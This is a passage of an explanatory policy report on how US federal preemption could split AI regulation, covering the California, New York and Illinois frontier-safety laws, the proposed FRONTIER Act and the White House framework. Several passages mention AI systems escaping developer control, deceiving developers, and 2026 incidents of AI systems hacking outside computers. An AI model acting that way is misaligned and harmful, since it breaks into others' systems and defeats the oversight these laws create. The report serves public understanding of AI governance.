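# Splitting AI regulation in the United States: federal control of catastrophic risk, state control of other harms

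## How federal law displaces state law, and which state AI laws are at stake

The United States has not settled who should regulate an AI model that could help cause mass deaths, or the same model when it harms a child or screens job applicants. Congress and the state legislatures both have the power to regulate these matters. As of December 2026, the states have done most of the legislating. Several bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would give the federal government sole authority over the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models, while the states would keep authority over harms to consumers, children and workers.

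Authority over nuclear power has been divided in a similar way for decades. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear power plants, while the states decide matters such as whether they need a plant and what its owner may charge for electricity.

### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The clause is the source of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption takes several forms, which differ mainly in how explicit Congress has to be.

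In express preemption, Congress says in the statute that it is displacing state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, give the example of a 1978 law that cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". A court applying such a clause knows that Congress meant to displace some state law, but still has to decide how much.

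Courts can infer field preemption without a preemption clause when federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is then invalid. Arizona, for example, made it a state crime for noncitizens to fail to carry registration papers that federal law already required. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that provision because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration.

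Conflict preemption is narrower and displaces only state rules that conflict with federal law. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both. Federal law required makers of generic drugs to use the same warning label as the brand-name product, but injured patients argued that state law required a stronger one. Generic makers could not do both on their own, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected the patients' claims. A conflict also exists when a company could obey both but the state rule would obstruct a federal goal. In the 1980s, federal regulators deliberately gave car makers a choice of restraint systems so that airbags would be introduced gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court rejected a suit that would have required airbags under state law, because that requirement would have removed the choice.

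Statutes that preempt state law often contain a savings clause, which lists the state law that Congress leaves in force. The AI bills would rely on such clauses to keep child safety and employment law with the states, but *Geier* shows that their protection can be limited. The car safety statute in that case had a savings clause under which compliance with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law. The Court held that this clause removed injury suits from the scope of the statute's express preemption clause, but that conflict preemption could still defeat a particular suit.

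Congress also chooses whether its standard is a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that food manufacturers, facing a wave of state labeling bills in the late 1980s, lobbied Congress for one national rule on nutrition labels. Congress set a strict ceiling, which states could enforce but not change. Congress took a mixed approach in 1967, when it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver. The industry found that it could manage with two standards.

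Where a statute is unclear, a presumption against preemption helps the states somewhat. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), courts have assumed that Congress does not displace the states' historic powers over matters such as health and safety unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". The presumption has weakened. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, the Supreme Court declined to apply it in an area with a long history of federal regulation. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court dropped it for statutes with an express preemption clause and looked only at the wording, though lower courts disagree about how broadly that holding applies.

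A state could present a catastrophic-risk AI law as ordinary public safety legislation. A developer could answer that no state has a tradition of regulating how companies train large models. The developer may not need that argument, because a federal AI statute would probably contain an express preemption clause, and its exact wording would matter more than any presumption.

### What Congress may not do: *Murphy v. NCAA*

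The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state law. A 1992 federal statute forbade states to authorize sports betting. New Jersey repealed some of its betting bans anyway, and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the professional leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the federal statute. The Court held that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot order state legislatures to pass a law or to refrain from passing one.

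The leagues had defended the statute as preemption. The Court replied that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting statute failed the second condition because forbidding states to authorize betting imposed no duty on bettors or casinos and gave them no rights. A federal statute that merely told states not to regulate AI could be challenged on the same ground.

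Fu and Phillips-Robins read the case to mean that Congress cannot bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating the private actors there. The opinion arguably leaves Congress a little more room. The Court discussed the 1978 airline clause, whose wording addresses the states, and treated it as valid because in effect it gave airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes subject only to federal limits. A drafter could try to write a ban on state AI laws the same way, as a right of developers to build models free of state rules. But airlines remained under extensive federal regulation after 1978, and the Court has not decided how little federal regulation would be enough. A bill that puts federal duties on AI developers and preempts state duties on the same subject avoids the problem. It would also be closer to past practice, since Congress has seldom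 displaced state law on a technology without replacing it with a federal rule.

### The three frontier-safety statutes

The proposed split would most directly displace the statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. These statutes share most of their wording. Each applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

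The three legislatures also define catastrophic risk alike, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

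California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models inside the company. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, since the law does not prescribe how safe a model has to be, but the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

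The other duties mostly concern information. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents".

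California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are a catastrophe that has actually happened and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack by an OpenAI system, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

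According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and then, on March 27, 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with legislators. The mid-2025 version of the bill would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, contains no such bar and closely follows California's text.

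New York added some requirements of its own. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York's RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections common elsewhere.

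Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit tests compliance, a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

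The statutes differ most in their deadlines, penalties and dates:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
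| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office can fine developers $1,000 a day over missing or false filings | Attorney general; the agency can fine developers $1,000 a day over missing or false filings |

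All three states require developers to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. Members of the public cannot sue for violations of the safety and reporting duties.

All three legislatures planned for federal rules. California and New York let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. California's law expressly yields to federal preemption, which changes little because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect anyway. California and Illinois also used preemption themselves, barring local governments from regulating how frontier developers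 handle catastrophic risk.

Because developers release the same models across the country, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard. That standard may become stricter, but CSIS, in an analysis that runs to June 2026, found that stricter proposals had failed. It also found that no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

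California has since changed direction. In September, amid alarm over AI systems that had broken into outside computers, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting recommendations, which include mandatory baseline standards, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals are not yet law, but if the legislature adopts them, a federal statute that displaces state law on catastrophic risk would remove these standards and powers as well as disclosure duties.

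### State laws on the uses of AI

Many more state laws deal with particular uses of AI. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to an NYU Center on Tech Policy count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Twenty-two states banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the other laws set up study bodies or funded research and regulated almost no one. For 2025, *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an article from the student publication Stanford Review, gives a rougher figure of more than 1,000 bills, about 11 percent of which became law. That would mean at least another hundred or so laws. According to the governor, California alone now has laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy, fraud and workers.

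Most of these laws apply to whoever uses an AI system or offers it to the public. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known exception. It covers systems that help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. It imposes duties on the companies that build these systems as well as those that use them, including a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Colorado's governor had doubts about the act's breadth, and legislators postponed it in 2025. Generally applicable law, such as the law of negligence, fraud and employment discrimination, also covers harm done with AI, even in states without an AI statute.

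### The position in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a statute that displaces the three frontier laws or the state laws on AI uses as a class, and none of the 2026 proposals has become law. It came closest with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

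President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the order cannot preempt them by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override state law, and Congress makes federal laws. An executive order instructs federal officials. It can bind anyone else only if the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

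Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them the power to do so, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress has given neither the president nor any agency a general power to set aside state AI laws.

According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. To win, the task force has to convince a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already overrides the state law. Losing funding might persuade a legislature to repeal a law, but the law stays in force until then. Developers therefore still have to comply with SB 53, and the New York and Illinois statutes will take effect on January 1, 2027 unless Congress, a court or the states themselves stop them.

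## The case for federal control of catastrophic risk alone

Supporters of a split would replace the three frontier-safety statutes with one federal law and leave most other state AI law in place. Their case starts from a principle in the economics of federalism, which Fu and Phillips-Robins apply to AI in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The principle is that each problem should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. A state can meet both conditions when it regulates tenant screening or chatbots in its schools, but it has much more trouble doing so when it regulates a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

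### Why catastrophic risk would go to the federal government

An engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on the power grid could do most of its damage far from the state that regulated the developer. California has a reason to regulate too little, because a strict rule would mostly protect people in other states while putting jobs and tax revenue at risk in California. A state with few developers has a reason to regulate too much, because the burden of its rules falls mostly on companies and users elsewhere. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), who sponsor the FRONTIER Act, made a similar point in an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *US Federal*. They wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50".

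So far, the states have done at least as much as Congress to regulate AI. California, where most of the leading developers' staff work, acted first. But people in other states had no vote on its law, which would matter more if California went beyond requiring disclosure and gave itself the power to shut models down.

Developers also sell frontier models in a national market. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and a developer can build many products on the same model. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that uniform rules make more sense for model development than for uses of AI. A company can adapt a hiring product for Illinois fairly cheaply, but it is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for the state. If states set different rules for training, the strictest would in effect apply everywhere.

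Congress has stepped in before when a single state seemed likely to set a national rule. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred state labeling rules and substituted a far weaker one. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw a demanding test from such cases, under which the state's rule must be an outlier, be flawed in substance, and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. The frontier-safety statutes are not outliers, since three states have adopted nearly the same text. State law on catastrophic risk is therefore not yet the "fifty-state patchwork" that one cosponsor warned of in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

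The argument from expertise is stronger, because it does not depend on the states disagreeing. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know what makes nerve agents hard to produce, and some of that knowledge is classified. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare the task to nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility and runs an accident response program, which few state agencies could match. Fu and Phillips-Robins also expect federal agencies to recruit AI specialists far more easily than states could. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already evaluates models for national security risks.

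Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), uses Illinois's audit requirement to show the limits of state regulation. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence", but the statute gives no agency explicit power to define these terms. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will tend to compete by causing developers the least trouble. A federal agency with rulemaking power could license auditors and revoke their licenses.

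Bullock sees a similar weakness in California. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. New York's new office can write rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He also argues that Congress should start now, because an agency cannot build this kind of competence during a crisis.

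The same reasoning favors state control of most other harms. States already supervise insurers, run school systems and enforce their own consumer and employment laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins also expect them to know local housing and insurance markets better than a federal agency would. States can also experiment. If one state writes a bad rule on AI in hiring, the damage is mostly local and other states can avoid the mistake, whereas a failed experiment with catastrophic risk could hurt people in every state.

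### Preemption no wider than the federal rules

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues from history for keeping the federal share narrow. Early power plants had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left retail sales to the states, a division nobody could have drawn in the 1880s. Bullock finds the same gradual adjustment in the history of railroads, aviation, nuclear power and telecommunications.

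He therefore recommends that Congress settle its own policy on a subject first and then preempt only state laws on that subject. A federal transparency rule for frontier models would justify preempting state transparency rules for frontier models, but not state laws on self-driving cars. He would also let the preemption expire, perhaps after two years, so that Congress has to reconsider it as the technology changes.

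The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. For three years, the draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thought its federal safety rules were the best anyone had proposed, but he opposed the draft as written because of that clause. A company might have to change how it trains a model to comply with a state law on children's chatbots, so a court could have treated that law as a regulation of development. He said one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replace only state rules on the same subjects, would be "a very reasonable compromise". The sponsors moved toward that position in July.

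### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Trahan proposed a revision in November, but the July text shows most clearly how a split would work.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered, and it includes any help with weapons that is not available from public sources, whereas the state laws refer to expert-level help. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form, as well as lawful federal activity. Because the definition requires a single incident, thousands of separate frauds that together cost $2 billion would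 probably remain under state control.

Duties increase with the size of the developer, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the smaller tiers. The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
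| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

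The state laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells little can avoid them. Because the federal bill includes a spending test, it would count such a laboratory as large once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as they do in California. The main change is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could prevent cursory ones. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

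Developers of any size would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so the bill would cover some incidents that California's definition misses.

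The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have a yearly audit, similar to the one in Illinois, that checks whether they follow their own frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. None of the three state laws contains such a standard. It would be hard to apply, since a verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

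To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to respond to its recommendations in writing within 14 days. The bill itself would not require the developer to follow them, although the Under Secretary's rules may require corrective action in some circumstances. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved lacked adequate safeguards. In return, the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but not from suits over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

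A developer that breaks these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The US attorney general, and any state attorney general who opts in, could sue to collect it.

The strongest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

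1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The Secretary can then issue a final order, based on a written finding, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding on the facts at that time.

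The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have about five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary generally could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could review only a final order. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

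The FRONTIER Act's procedure would also limit the federal government. Bullock recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a new Anthropic model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

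Section 9 of the bill deals with state law. It bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- transparency, meaning disclosure of how a developer manages and tests for catastrophic risk;
- outside auditing and verification of that work;
- incident reporting.

It then reserves four areas for the states:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
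- rules on how deployers and users use AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI;
- rules on what AI state governments buy and how they use it.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, section 9 matches preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The bill's text largely supports this description. Each subject it closes to the states has a federal counterpart, and the list of closed subjects omits whistleblower protection, which the bill does not provide. It is unclear whether the bill would preempt some state measures, such as a shutdown power. One important departure from Bullock's advice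 is that the preemption has no expiry date. The June draft would have preempted far more state law, but only for three years.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals

The two leading American developers have also proposed a split. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common model and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. OpenAI proposes that Congress build on the three state laws and then preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", while leaving youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education to the states.

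OpenAI's blueprint would give the federal government less power over individual models than the FRONTIER Act would. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Khan also warns that Congress could preempt state law years before CAISI has the methods to replace it, and that courts would have to define "the same frontier safety risks" if Congress did not.

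Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a different position at first. Khan notes that in June it proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. But in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave the government a much narrower blocking power. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same casualty and damage thresholds. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would preempt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights law alone.

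Safety advocates objected mainly to what the public would get in exchange for that preemption. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves, which Bullock said would lead them to compete on price and leniency. The court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards. Hashim did consider some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on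 company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his fuller statement, which compares preemption of AI safety law to the Atomic Energy Act. Cimino wrote that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He said the new wording would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. That would leave states more room to set standards for evaluators than the FRONTIER Act does.

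Cimino defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse of the blocking power, but accepted that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government can never use that power. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work roughly that way, and their short time limits partly address Cimino's concern about abuse.

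### What the split depends on

The split can work only if courts and companies can tell catastrophic risk from other harm. Some cases are easy to classify, such as help with making a nerve agent, which would fall under federal control, or a biased hiring tool, which would fall under state control. Cyber risk is harder to classify because the same skill lets a model break into one person's bank account or into a payment network, and nobody knows before an attack whether the damage will pass $1 billion. A developer may also use the same training, tests and safeguards to prevent both kinds of attack.

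The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by barring states from regulating specific subjects instead of model development as a whole. Its clause on minors, unlike its clause on deployers, does not exclude rules that affect how a developer trains a model. But the bill also relies on the term "generally applicable law," and LawAI reports that experts agree very little on what it means in AI preemption. At a minimum, it describes laws that do not single out AI.

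The split also depends on how well the federal regulator does its job. In July, Bullock had doubts about the Commerce Department because Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. He still thought the legal powers were worth creating because a later official might use them. Fu and Phillips-Robins raise the opposite concern, that a single AI regulator could become a bottleneck. Critics say that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration slow innovation more than safety requires.

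The bill's timetable could create the gap that Khan described. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If section 9 displaces the existing state laws, as the sponsors intend, there might be no law requiring a published framework or a compliance audit during that year. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, that duty would never start, and the states would still be barred from imposing an equivalent one.

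## The case for wider federal control of AI development

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still force a developer to change how it trains its models by passing a law on a harm other than catastrophic risk, such as biased lending. The White House and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want Congress to prevent that. They would put the development of AI models under federal control whatever the risk, and leave states mainly to regulate how people use AI.

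### The argument

Supporters of wider federal control mainly argue that model development inherently crosses state lines. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, calls it "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Cato divides AI policy into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The more a layer affects the whole country, the stronger the case for federal control. A state can reasonably decide where a data center goes, but rules on training a model affect its users everywhere.

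Supporters also object that the largest states end up making national policy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares this to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, after which farmers across the country changed their practices to keep selling there. A farmer could, in theory, raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot divide the training of a model this way.

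The pork producers sued, but the Supreme Court upheld California's law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A state rule is therefore not invalid merely because it changes how companies work elsewhere, which is one reason supporters of wider federal control want a federal statute. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accepts that AI is interstate but argues that this allows Congress to regulate it without barring states from doing so. That is correct as a matter of law, but the policy objection remains that Californians would be choosing the rules for everyone else.

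Another argument for wider federal control is that differences between state laws raise compliance costs, especially for small firms. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this argument about comprehensive data privacy laws, which more than 20 states have. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Juan Londoño of Cato draws the same lesson from earlier digital technologies, calling a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." This evidence comes from privacy and other technology laws, and it applies to some AI laws better than others. The three frontier-safety statutes are nearly identical and reserve their heavier duties for large companies, so they place little burden on small firms.

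Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, adds that lawmakers in 2026 know as little about where AI is heading as lawmakers in 1996 knew about the internet. She credits light regulation for American leadership online and notes that European privacy law delayed some AI product launches in Europe. Her argument counts against detailed rules from any government, so it favors federal control only if Congress would regulate more lightly than the states.

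Finally, supporters say that rivalry with China makes delay more harmful. Kevin Frazier, a research fellow at Cato, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development while adversaries used their own laws and resources to compete. He was warning about what states might do. The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 are unlikely to slow developers much, but the shutdown powers and mandatory standards that California is considering could slow them more.

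### The 2025 moratorium

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws without writing federal rules to replace them. On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate committee's chair, Ted Cruz (R-Texas), released a Senate version in June that linked the ban to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, notes that Cruz also left out the House's narrow exemption for criminal laws.

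The moratorium went much further than the argument about model development can justify. It would have covered an Illinois law on automated hiring decisions, for example, which does not force a developer to retrain a model for the whole country. LawAI considered the moratorium unprecedented in its scope and in its lack of an accompanying federal policy, although Congress had used preemption to deregulate before, as it did with airlines. The lack of federal duties would also have exposed the moratorium to a challenge under *Murphy v. NCAA*.

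Cantwell led the effort to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, and only one senator voted to keep it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, says the vote stalled preemption in Congress until the White House revived it.

### The executive order

President Trump turned next to the courts and to federal funding. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. It also directed officials to prepare the way for a federal statute preempting those laws. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the subjects that the order would leave to the states include child safety, most data center policy, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

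The order tells the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Both arguments face difficulties. Courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, but the pork producers made that argument and lost. Federal agencies have also written few regulations on model development, so a state law on that subject has few to conflict with.

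In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), Cantwell said the order threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts for protecting residents from "AI-powered frauds, scams, and deepfakes". Cato answers that the order lets states keep enforcing existing laws that apply to everyone. States could therefore still enforce a general fraud statute, but perhaps not one written specifically for deepfakes.

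### The White House framework and "undue burden"

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for on a federal statute. The four-page framework is not law and recommends against creating a new AI regulator. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework would instead rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

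The framework asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In particular, states could not:

- regulate AI development;
- penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law;
- unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

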